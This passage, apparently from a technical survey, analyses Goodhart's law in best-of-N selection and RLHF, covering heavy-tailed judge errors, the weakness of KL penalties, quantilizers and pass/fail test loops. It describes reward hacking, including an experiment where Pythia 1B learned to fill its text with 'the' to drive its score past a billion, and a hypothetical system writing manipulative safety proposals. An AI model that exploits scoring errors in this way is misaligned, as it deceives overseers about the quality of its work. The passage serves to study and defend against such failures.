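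These results describe limits, so they may apply only after a very large number of draws. The additive version of the glitch satisfies the conditions of Theorem 6 because its error is a mixture of two normal distributions, yet a user would do worse with 1,000 draws than with 100.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials of each setting. Quality had a standard deviation of 2 and, in all but one case, error had a standard deviation of 1, so the score had a correlation of about 0.89 with quality. With normal error, quality kept rising as N increased. They also ran six combinations with log-normal or Student-t error (a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails). Despite this high correlation, quality in five of the six peaked somewhere around 100 or 1,000 draws and then declined, and in the sixth it peaked near the top of the range. The remaining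 case used Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, and selection never produced a clear gain.

Thomas and Kwa had in mind a case where someone asks an AI system for many proposals on how to make AI safe and keeps the one that human judges rate highest. Nobody knows how heavy-tailed the proposals' true quality is, so *When is Goodhart catastrophic* recommends making the judges' errors light-tailed.

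### Plateaus and reversals

Exponential error falls between the two theorems, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang solve that case for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let the error have density λe^(−λx) for x ≥ 0, so that it averages 1/λ. Exponential variables are *memoryless*: if you know that an error exceeds some value, the amount by which it exceeds that value has the same distribution as the original error. Once the threshold is above 1, every output needs some help from error, and raising the threshold by a point cuts every output's chance of passing by the same factor, e^(−λ). The mix of good and bad outputs stops changing. Average quality stays at

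(λe^λ − e^λ + 1) / (λ(e^λ − 1)),

and the correlation between score and quality above the threshold is exactly zero. If the average error is 0.1, the plateau is at 0.90 and begins with the top tenth of scores. If the average error is 1, the plateau is at 0.58, barely above the 0.50 of a random output. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law, since further selection is useless but does no damage.

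They speak of a *strong* Goodhart's law when score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and power-law errors produce this even though they are independent of quality. Suppose the error's density falls as x^(−β), with β > 3. An error known to exceed x is then, on average, x/(β − 2) larger than x, so the overshoot is proportional to what the output needed. Among outputs that pass a high threshold m, those of quality g therefore have an average score of

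m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

which falls as g rises. With β = 4 and a threshold of 11, an output of quality 0 needs an error of 11 and overshoots by 5.5 on average, for a score of 16.5. An output of quality 1 needs only 10, overshoots by 5 and scores 16. The worse output gets the higher score because it needed the bigger mistake to get in.

For β near 4, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that the correlation can reach about −1/2, even when errors are small overall. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected outputs first increases, then falls sharply towards the average of all outputs without dropping below it. "Harmful" here therefore means that a strict threshold does worse than a moderate one, but no worse than having no threshold.

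When both error and quality follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If quality does, the correlation between score and quality among top scorers tends to 1, and the score becomes an excellent guide. If error does, the correlation turns negative, but this may take extreme selection. In one plot, with error falling as x⁻³·⁵ and quality as x⁻⁷, the downturn begins only when selection keeps about one output in four million.

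El-Mhamdi and Hoang also computed a case with log-normal error in which quality rose, fell and then rose again, though they warn that the numerical results may be unreliable. Log-normal error is subexponential and quality in that case is bounded, so Theorem 5 applies and the second rise, if it is real, can't last.

### Three outcomes when quality has a ceiling

Many tasks have a best possible output, such as a correct answer. For bounded quality and independent error, Gui and colleagues reduce the question to one number. Let p(x) be the density of the error, and look at how fast its logarithm falls at x, which is −d/dx log p(x). Call the limit of this slope for very large errors λ. The expected quality of best-of-N then tends to

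E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

which is the average quality after giving each output extra weight e^(λV).

With normal error, the slope grows without bound, λ is infinite, and quality tends to the maximum. With Laplace error, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), the slope is 1/b and quality levels off between the average and the maximum. With power-law or log-normal error, the slope tends to zero, all the weights become equal, and best-of-N ends up no better than a random choice.

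This is because a high score can come from a good output, a large error, or both. For a given score, an output that is one point better implies an error that is one point smaller, and the slope measures how much more likely the smaller error is. Under normal error, it is far more likely at extreme scores. Under a power law, an error of 999 is hardly more likely than an error of 1,000, so the score provides almost no information about the output.

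In the simplest case, half the outputs are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0), and an AI judge scores each one as V plus an error. Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1, and an output scores s, where s is more than 1. A right answer needs an error of s − 1 to get that score, and a wrong answer needs an error of s. The smaller error is e times as likely, so the probability that the answer is right is e/(1 + e), or 73%. This doesn't depend on s, so a score of 100 is no better evidence than a score of 2. With ten draws, the probability that the highest-scoring output is right is already within a percentage point of 73%, and more draws never take it past that. Halving the scale of the errors raises this limit to 88%, and doubling it lowers the limit to 62%.

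The same calculation for other errors gives the chance that an answer with a given score is right:

| Score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

At a score of 3, the Student-t judge looks slightly more reliable than the Laplace one. Gui and colleagues calculate that when half the answers are right, the best number of draws is 5 for Student-t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). Tripling the size of the errors did not change these figures. The best number of draws depends mostly on how heavy the tail is, while the size of the errors mostly determines performance at that number.

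They also show that a higher score can mean lower expected quality if the logarithm of the error's density isn't concave. If such an error is independent of quality and its density is smooth enough and positive everywhere, then for some mix of two quality levels, expected quality falls over some range as the score rises.

Their simulations followed these predictions. They used quality spread evenly over a fixed range, up to 512 draws, and correlations between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. With normal error, quality rose throughout. Laplace error never produced a clear decline. Student-t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom made quality rise and then fall at every correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although it must eventually return to average. A developer who never draws more than 512 candidates could treat a check with 30 degrees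 of freedom as if its errors were normal.

### Heavy tails defeat the usual training penalty

Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a base model to earn higher scores from a reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of producing an output to the base model's, averaged over the trained model's outputs. Developers hope that keeping the trained model close to the base model limits how much it can exploit the reward model's errors.

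Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the base model's scores have a heavy tail. For any target M and any allowance ε, however small, some model has an average score above M and a KL divergence below ε. The construction moves a small probability c/t onto outputs that score above t. This raises the average score by about c or more, and the penalty is at most about

(c/t) · log(1 / P(U > t)).

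With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose the chance that the base model's output scores above x is x⁻³ (for x ≥ 1), so it scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ times. If the trained model does so once in 10,000 times, the average score rises by about 150, while the KL divergence is only about 0.003. If it instead produces outputs scoring above a billion once in ten million times, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is about 700 times smaller. With an exponential tail, raising the score threshold doesn't reduce the divergence in this way, because a gain of c requires a divergence of about c however high the threshold is.

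A model like this behaves exactly like the base model 9,999 times in 10,000. If true quality is light-tailed, a small divergence limits how far average quality can move, so the score can go to infinity while quality stays where it started. This result holds whether or not quality and error are independent. But if they are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the best model for the penalised objective grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

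The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which might still improve quality. They are more worried about the common practice of steering the divergence towards a fixed value. A model already at that value can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up a little quality elsewhere.

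To test whether training could go wrong in this way, the researchers trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a penalty that adjusted automatically to reach a target divergence. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as true quality and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with a few too many instances of "the". Later it wrote little else, and its score passed a billion. Because the error was artificial, the run shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

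### Why capping helps training but rarely helps best-of-N

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would have prevented this failure. If no output can score above 10, making one output in 10,000 extreme adds almost nothing to the average score. But when large values are real, a cap hides the differences between them. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards gets the same reward whether it loses a lot or everything.

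Best-of-N depends only on how the check ranks the candidates, as Gui and colleagues emphasise, so the same remedy doesn't help there. Taking the logarithm of every positive score turns a glitched 100 into 4.6 but leaves it in first place. An order-preserving transformation like this can make heavy-tailed scores perfectly normal without changing any winner.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment that raised the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which made the tails much heavier. Under a KL penalty, quality as measured by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training went on. Best-of-N would have picked the same outputs at every power, because the change never affects which of two outputs scores higher.

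A hard cap can still change best-of-N, because it creates ties. In the glitch example, suppose all scores are capped at 3 and the system chooses at random among the outputs that reach the cap. About 17 in 1,000 outputs reach it on ordinary scores, with an average quality of 1.75, compared with one in 1,000 that reaches it because of a glitch. With 1,000 draws, the winner's expected quality is then 1.66, about twice what it was without the cap, and adding more draws doesn't change it. A cap at 5 would be too high, since five out of six tied outputs would be glitches. A low cap stops the system from selecting among mistakes, but it also reduces selection among good outputs. Choosing the cap well requires knowing roughly the score at which mistakes begin.

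### A bound on the score is not a bound on quality

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for best-of-N, from which they conclude that it avoids the severe form of this failure even when rewards are heavy-tailed. This seems to contradict the return to random choice. Their bound assumes that the chance of a reward larger than t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some constants K and θ. The assumption allows heavy tails when θ is below 1 but excludes power laws. Under it, best-of-N raises the expected reward by at most an amount that grows like (log N)^(1/θ).

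The reward in this bound is the score, U. The bound doesn't guarantee a minimum for true quality, so the two results are compatible. Suppose the chance of an error above x is exp(−√x), which makes θ equal to 1/2, and quality is bounded. The largest error is then around 21 among 100 draws and 85 among 10,000. The score grows slowly, as the bound requires, and quality still returns to average.

The bound does show a difference between best-of-N and KL-penalised training. Best-of-N can't make any output more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw. The trained model in the example above made its extreme outputs 10¹⁴ times as likely, yet the KL penalty stayed small because it averages over all outputs. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises such large ratios more heavily. In their experiments, quality then rose and levelled off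 instead of collapsing. For best-of-N with independent errors, the bound also limits the shortfall, since the score can't rise far and quality doesn't drop below average.

### The dispute over the word "catastrophic"

Thomas and Kwa call a return to average quality "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that this isn't very bad, since it is no worse than not selecting. The reader worried that an AI company could take the theorem as reassurance that optimising for a flawed score at worst does no harm.

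The authors replied that they had borrowed the word from *catastrophic forgetting*, a machine learning term for a model losing its skill at one task after training on another. Such a model does no worse at the first task than if it had never learned it. They added that their assumptions rule out anything worse. This holds for selection because, if errors are independent of quality, a better output is at least as likely as a worse one to beat any given set of rivals. Selection therefore can't bring expected quality below the average of all outputs unless errors depend on quality.

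They also replied that the starting point may be bad. A company trains a base model on human feedback because the base model isn't good enough to release, and if the training adds nothing to true quality, the company is left with the model it wanted to fix. They argued that for a very capable system, behavior no better than the starting point could be a disaster.

For best-of-N, the objection seems mostly right about the output and wrong about the consequences. A programmer who uses the glitched check to choose among 5,000 versions gets an ordinary program, which wastes computing but is not catastrophic. That program has a score of 100, however, and anyone who skips a review because of that score is worse off than someone who took the first draft knowing it was one.

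### Why the authors call this effect regressional

Thomas and Kwa present the heavy-tailed case as regressional because the check adds error from the same distribution to every output, as in the normal model. The case looks like the extremal effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, since score and quality diverge at extreme scores. In an extremal case, however, the check fails because extreme outputs are different in kind.

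Under this classification, *Goodhart Taxonomy* goes too far in claiming that the top scorer is the best choice whenever only the regressional effect is at work. The claim holds for normal errors but not for power-law errors. In their reply to the reader, the authors explained that they assumed independence to show that selection can fail even when error and quality are unrelated. One of them added that the extremal effect is probably more important than the regressional one.

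## The view that errors are worst where scores are highest

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* praises its use of mathematics but finds it implausible that quality and error are independent. The reviewer argues that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a check works on the ordinary outputs that led someone to choose it, but on other kinds of output its scores may be unrelated to quality or even negatively correlated with it. For example, counting smiles on human-looking faces is a fair way to estimate how many people are happy, unless lifelike dolls far outnumber people. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a plan for making AI safe, but perhaps not one written by a very capable system to manipulate its readers. The reviewer doesn't expect such errors to behave like random noise.

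Another reader argued that the assumption that errors are independent of quality suits only small variations between outputs. Within that range, almost any relation between the outputs' features is close to linear, and errors made up of many small contributions tend to be normally distributed and unrelated to quality. But hard selection looks for outputs that differ a lot from the usual ones. One of the post's authors replied by defending independence as a toy model. The author argued that features that both improve a plan and raise its rating, such as a reliable way to shut the AI down, might vary separately from features that only raise the rating, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone.

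### Scores beyond the ordinary range

*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates the extremal effect with sugar. When sugar was scarce, a taste for it led people to nutritious food. Now that people can get as much sugar as they like, the same taste makes them less healthy.

The post's geometric example is a correlated normal cloud inside a circle. Suppose score and quality are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, and no output can lie more than 3 units from the centre. This boundary removes only about 3% of outputs, and the correlation among the rest is still 0.88.

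| Score | Average quality without the boundary | Average quality with the boundary | Share of outputs that score higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 in 7 |
| 2.1 | 1.89 | 1.69 | 1 in 190 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.46 | 1 in 9,400 |
| 2.8 | 2.52 | 0.96 | 1 in 9 million |
| 3.0 | 2.70 | 0 | none |

At a score of u, the circle limits quality to √(9 − u²). This limit is 2.14 at a score of 2.1, which leaves room for most of the outputs that the correlation would produce, but only 1.08 at a score of 2.8. The average error is 0.4 at the lower score and 1.8 at the higher one. The winner's quality therefore peaks at a few hundred draws and then falls, although neither score nor quality has a heavy tail.

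When a plot of quality against score forms a circle, the highest-scoring output has average quality, but with other shapes it can be worse. If a judge gives its top mark to a file that is nearly all comments, the highest-scoring output is a program that does almost nothing.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a less abstract case, in which a designer chooses a content recommendation algorithm by its predicted effect on a user's satisfaction. The user's tastes drift towards what the algorithm has already shown them, and the prediction underestimates this drift. Among 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available algorithm had a true satisfaction of 56,539. The simulation shows how one wrong assumption in a check can do no harm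 for most candidates but cause a very large error for the one that scores highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn, however, that this simplified example is not compelling evidence about practice.

### Normal errors that are larger for bad outputs

Normal errors are safe only if good and bad outputs get errors of the same size, though the previous section's theorems might suggest that they are safe in general. Suppose half the answers to a question are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). An AI judge's errors are normal and average zero for both, but their standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. This could happen if right answers resemble each other while wrong ones vary a lot, with some looking absurd and others brilliant.

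With this judge, the probability that an answer is right peaks at 73%, at a score of 2.4. It falls to 62% at a score of 4, 42% at 5, and 17% at 6. A right answer needs an error of 5 to score 6, which is five standard deviations. A wrong answer needs an error of 6, but that is only 4.6 standard deviations because the judge's errors vary more on wrong answers.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result for quality that stays within fixed bounds. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation σ(v) that depends continuously on quality v, and one quality level has the most variable errors, then the winner's quality tends to that level as the number of draws grows. If the level is below average, best-of-N ends up worse than a random choice. The logarithm of the probability density of a score s at quality v contains

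−s²/(2σ(v)²) + sv/σ(v)².

The first term depends on the spread of the errors and grows with s². The second is larger for higher-quality outputs but grows only linearly with s, so at extreme scores the spread of the errors determines which outputs are selected.

They simulated both directions, with six settings for each and up to 512 draws. When errors were more variable for good outputs, quality was highest at 512 draws in all six settings. When errors were more variable for bad outputs, quality rose and then clearly fell in four of the six. The largest fall was 1.9 standard deviations of quality, which left the selected output worse than a random one. In one of these four settings, the check still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a developer who tested it on pairs might well have approved it.

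### When wrong answers overtake right ones

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose scores are normal, with mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r for right answers and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. The largest of n normal draws lies very roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, the two leaders draw level when

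μ_r + σ_r √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp((μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²)).

In the judge example, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, so n* is exp(5.56), or about 260 draws. The exact probabilities for that example are as follows.

| Draws | Chance that the winner is right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 260 | 64% |
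| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% |

The chance of a right answer peaks between 10 and 20 draws, long before the crossover. It falls below 50%, the level of a random choice, only after more than 3,000 draws. Yano and colleagues say that n* is a rough scale and not the best number of draws. n* is too low here partly because √(2 ln n) overestimates the average maximum. For 260 draws, the formula gives 3.3 standard deviations, while the true value is about 2.8.

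The formula is also very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the difference is 0.2 instead of 0.3, n* rises to about 270,000, and if it is 0.5, n* drops to 7. Estimating a safe number of draws this way therefore requires measuring precisely how much scores vary.

The model also allows the opposite pattern. A second draw helps only if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which for normal scores means that right answers have the higher mean. The result after very many draws depends on the tails of the two score distributions. If right answers score lower on average but vary more, additional draws first increase errors and later reduce them. Even when the top-scoring answer is almost certain to be right eventually, reaching that point may take many draws. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 draws is still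 wrong about 6% of the time, whereas a perfect check would fail only if all 100 answers were wrong.

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a stopping rule that works without knowing which answers are correct. The rule fits two normal distributions to the candidates' scores, treats the distribution with the higher mean as the right answers, and computes n*. It stops drawing candidates early if the wrong answers have the larger spread. This relies on right answers scoring higher on average. If a judge gives higher scores to a common wrong answer, the rule labels the two groups the wrong way round.

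### Unbiased checks that select the worst outputs

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a 2023 sequel to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, shows that selection can do unlimited harm even if the check is right on average at every level of quality. In its example, the check's scores for bad outputs are far off, and are equally likely to be too high or too low.

For example, suppose quality is standard normal and the check scores every above-average output correctly. An output a standard deviations below average scores either a² or −(a² + 2a), with equal probability. These average to −a, its true quality. Mild selection helps, since outputs that score at least 1, about a quarter of the total, have an average quality of 0.51. But to score at least 4, an output must be either at least 4 standard deviations above average or at least 2 below it and given the higher of its two possible scores. The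 second case is about 360 times as likely. Outputs that score at least 4, about 1 in 88, therefore have an average quality of −2.4. The highest-scoring of 1,000 draws is typically about 3 standard deviations below average.

These errors become enormous as quality gets worse, and the post leaves it as an exercise to find an example where their variance stays limited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proof that selection can be infinitely harmful provides one. In their example, quality is never above zero, and −V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. At every quality level the errors average zero and have the same variance, so a comparison of typical error sizes would reveal nothing. The difference lies far out in the tail, where the density of the error at quality v falls as x^(−β), with

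β = 4 + 1/(1 − v).

The exponent is 5 for the best outputs and approaches 4 for the worst. As the threshold rises, the slightly heavier tail of the bad outputs matters more, and average quality falls towards minus infinity.

The quality of the selected outputs falls very slowly as the threshold rises, however. Worse outputs are exponentially rarer, but their errors have heavier tails. Balancing these two effects gives a most common quality among the selected outputs of about 1 − √(ln m), where m is the threshold in units of the typical error. Reaching a quality of −9 takes a threshold of about e¹⁰⁰. The theorem proves that equal variances don't protect against this failure, but no real selection loop would reach thresholds that high.

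### Better accuracy can make selection worse

A counterexample in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows that light-tailed errors are not enough without independence. In the example, quality is standard normal. The check's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, and the check is exactly right for all other outputs.

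If all outputs had the larger errors, the normal model would apply, and the quality of the selected outputs would rise without limit as the threshold rises. Removing the errors from the very good and very bad outputs stops this rise. An output of quality 3 now scores 3, while a mediocre output can score 6 if its error is large enough. To score above a high threshold t, a very good output must have quality above t, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). A mediocre output of quality v needs an error above t − v, which has a much higher probability of roughly exp(−(t − v)²/8). Nearly all the top scorers are therefore mediocre.

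In the counterexample, average quality approaches 1 as the threshold rises, rather than returning to 0 as originally guessed. Among the mediocre outputs, better ones still need smaller errors to pass the threshold, and this advantage grows with the threshold until almost all of the selected outputs are near the upper edge of the mediocre range. The selected outputs' average quality is 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at 100. If all outputs had the larger errors, these averages would be about 2.1 and 20.

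The counterexample's main point still holds after this correction. Selection still beats a random choice, but making the check more accurate has limited how much selection can help. In the independent model, excellent outputs win partly because the check overrates them as often as it overrates mediocre ones. If a developer improves the check only on excellent work, it stops overrating excellent outputs but not mediocre ones.

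Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependence more systematically for two families of distributions. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal with covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average quality of the selected outputs is then approximately

m · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

Dependence between error and quality can bring the quality of selected outputs closer to their scores. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25. If the two are uncorrelated, the selected outputs have 80% of the quality that their scores indicate. If the check tends to overrate good outputs, with a covariance of 0.25, this falls to 71%. If it tends to underrate good outputs and overrate bad ones, with a covariance of −0.25, it rises to 100%.

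Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error, which keeps the formula positive. Without that assumption, a strongly negative covariance between the two can make quality fall as the score rises. But in a jointly normal model, quality and score have the same straight-line relation at every score, so such a check would tend to score worse outputs higher even in ordinary use, and a small test would reveal the problem. For a check to work on ordinary outputs but fail at the highest scores, quality and error must depend on each other in some other way.

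Their second family has this property. Quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and errors follow a power law whose largest values occur only for outputs with a quality close to zero. As the threshold m rises, the average quality of the selected outputs tends to zero, the worst possible value, in proportion to m^(−(b − 1)), where b is the exponent of the error's density. A larger b means a lighter tail, so quality falls faster when the tail is lighter. But the share of outputs that pass the threshold falls at the same rate, so keeping one output in N gives an average quality of about 1/N far enough into the tail, whatever the value of b. For a loop that draws a fixed number of candidates, quality falls because large errors occur on bad outputs, and following the advice to make errors light-tailed neither helps nor hurts.

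(Majka and El-Mhamdi don't use "weak" and "strong" as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do. They call Goodhart's law strong only when quality falls to its minimum, and count a return to average quality as weak.)

### Staying close to ordinary outputs

If a check can be trusted only on ordinary outputs, the obvious remedy is to limit how far selection moves from them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends picking an option whose score is high, but not so high that the option comes from a very different domain.

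Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* makes this precise. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, illustrates the problem with a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is among ordinary outputs. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary output, however the errors depend on quality. With the coin-flip check above, picking at random from the top quarter gives an average quality of 0.51, while picking the best of 1,000 gives about −3.

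Best-of-10 has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/10, since it makes no output more than ten times as likely as it is in a single draw. But in the normal model with equal variances, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top tenth of a large batch, gives an average quality of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for best-of-10. The quantilizer needs many more draws, most of which the system discards.

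The guarantee depends on ordinary outputs being safe. If one ordinary output in a million causes a disaster, a choice from the top thousandth could cause one as often as once in a thousand times. Caution also lowers quality when the check is sound. With 1,000 draws in the normal model, taking the top scorer would have given a quality of 2.29.

A more flexible limit uses the *chi-squared divergence*. Let w be the factor by which selection changes an output's probability. The divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over ordinary outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, selection can't move the average of any quantity, including the error, by more than √χ² of that quantity's standard deviations. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee based on this divergence and a minimum correlation ρ between score and quality among ordinary outputs. With gains in standard deviations,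 the argument gives

gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

It works by splitting the score into a part proportional to quality and a remainder uncorrelated with quality. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so selection can raise its average by at most the square root in the formula.

For best-of-N, χ² equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). If scores are normal and have a correlation of 0.9 with quality, best-of-10 is guaranteed to raise quality by at least 0.71 standard deviations, no matter how error and quality depend on each other. The guaranteed gain shrinks as N increases further and disappears after about 55 draws. Quality may well keep rising, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

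The previous section described a trained model that produced outputs scoring above a million once in 10,000 times, with a KL divergence of only 0.003. Its chi-squared divergence would be about ten billion, so a chi-squared penalty would rule it out. But such a penalty also rules out making rare, excellent outputs common, so it is most useful when the base model is already capable.

Audrey Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to selection in 2025 with a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which maximises the average score minus a penalty of β/2 times χ². It gives each output whose score U is above a bar λ a weight of (U − λ)/β and discards the rest, with λ set so that the weights average to 1. It then picks an output at random according to these weights, so it doesn't always take the top scorer. A large β keeps the choice close to ordinary outputs, while a small β makes the method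 behave more like best-of-N. Gui and colleagues describe the rule as "scaling-monotone", meaning that additional draws don't make it worse. Someone still has to choose β, and the right value depends on how wrong the check is, because too large a β makes too little use of a good check.

### Predictions without independence

Dropping the assumption that error is independent of quality makes the theory more realistic but far less informative. One participant in the discussion of the 2023 post and its successors concluded that without this assumption one can predict effectively nothing and justify almost any outcome. In a sense this is true, because error is just the score minus quality. For any curve relating expected quality to the score, some dependence between error and quality produces that curve. A supporter of this view can therefore explain a failure, a plateau or a success equally well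 afterwards.

A reply in the same discussion said the question then becomes how good the outputs with extremely high errors are. The respondent expected errors to have heavier tails than quality, and thought an output overrated by trillions of points was unlikely to be especially good. This is a judgment about which outputs a check overrates, and no theorem supports it. The respondent also said that most metrics work only because people notice when they stop tracking what matters and fix them. If people keep updating a check that is as capable as the system it judges, errors might even stay smaller than differences in quality.

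The objection also goes too far, because the bounds for quantilizers and chi-squared limits hold under any dependence. Gui and colleagues also prove, under any dependence, that more draws can make best-of-N worse only if average quality falls somewhere as the score rises, and that the curve of quality against the number of draws never has more turning points than the curve of quality against score rank. A developer who can establish the true quality of a large pool of candidates can therefore sort them by score and check whether average quality falls near the top, without assuming anything about the errors.

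## Whether the argument holds for pass-or-fail checks

The theorems in the previous sections concern checks that score outputs on a scale. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no extreme scores to select. If quality is also 1 or 0, the error can only be −1, 0 or +1, so it has no tail. The error also can't be independent of quality unless the check is perfect, because only a wrong output can pass by mistake and only a correct one can fail by mistake. The effect of selection therefore has to be worked out separately for these checks.

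### Retrying a single task

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that a correct attempt passes, and f the false-pass rate. An attempt is correct and passes with probability a = τp. It passes, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The share of passing outputs that are correct is therefore

precision = a/s = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

The formula is easier to read as odds. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is correct are p to 1 − p, and a pass multiplies them by τ/f. A test suite that passes every correct program and one in twenty wrong programs multiplies the odds by 20. If half of all attempts are correct, the odds after a pass are 20 to 1, which is a 95% chance that the program is correct. If one attempt in a hundred is correct, the odds after a pass are 20 to 99, or 17%.

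Now suppose a loop retries until something passes, with at most N independent attempts. Summing over attempts as in the first section, but for correct passes and only up to attempt N, gives the chance of ending with a correct output:

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that draws all N outputs at once and picks at random among those that pass. The proof assigns each output a random arrival time, so picking at random among the passing outputs is the same as keeping the one that arrived first. The two kinds of loop therefore succeed equally often.

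The second factor in the formula is the chance that anything passes, which rises towards 1 as N grows. The first factor, the precision, doesn't depend on N, so retrying one task with independent attempts does not lower the precision of what passes. A program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. The shortfall averages 1 − a/s for every N, whereas in the normal model it more than doubled between 10 draws and 1,000.

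Retrying still can't raise the chance of a correct output above the check's precision. In the earlier example of a suite that accepts one wrong program in ten (p = 0.2, τ = 1 and f = 0.1), that chance is 20% after one attempt, 58% after five and 69% after ten, and it levels off at 71%. With a perfect check, it would reach 89% after ten attempts and keep rising. Iyengar shows that false passes lower the chance of success by at most N · f over N attempts, so a short loop with a good check does almost as well as one with a perfect check. For example, a false-pass rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers it by at most one percentage point over ten attempts.

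Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse the same loop with no limit on attempts. In the notation used here, their result is that the loop improves on a single unchecked draw by

p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s.

Selection therefore beats a random draw whenever correct outputs pass more often than wrong ones, and does worse only if wrong outputs pass more often. If f, the rate at which wrong outputs pass, is zero, as with a program that checks formal proofs, everything that passes is correct.

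Rejecting correct outputs does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the loop can try again. If both τ and f fall by half, precision stays the same and the loop takes twice as many attempts. That is acceptable only when more attempts are available. Iyengar used records of a coding agent whose patches an AI model had judged. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches that the judge rated below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter threw out correct patches and there were no further attempts to replace them.

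### Why late passes are worse when tasks differ

A developer who runs an agent on a hundred bug reports doesn't know p for each one. If nine attempts at a task have failed the check, the task is probably hard, and most passes on a hard task are false. So across a collection of tasks, precision can fall as the number of attempts grows, even though it is constant on each task.

Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with attempts succeeding 50% of the time, and half are hard, with attempts succeeding 1% of the time. The check passes every correct output (τ = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). As calculated above, an output that passes is 95% likely to be correct on an easy task and 17% likely on a hard one.

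| Attempt on which an output first passes | Share of these outputs from hard tasks | Share that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 87% |
| 2 | 18% | 81% |
| 3 | 31% | 71% |
| 5 | 64% | 45% |
| 10 | 98% | 18% |

By the tenth attempt, the loop has finished almost all the easy tasks, so nearly all the outputs it still checks come from hard ones, although the check itself is no worse than on the first attempt.

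The next table follows what happens to all the tasks as the developer allows more attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct output | Tasks with a wrong output that passed | Tasks where nothing passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 13.3% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% |
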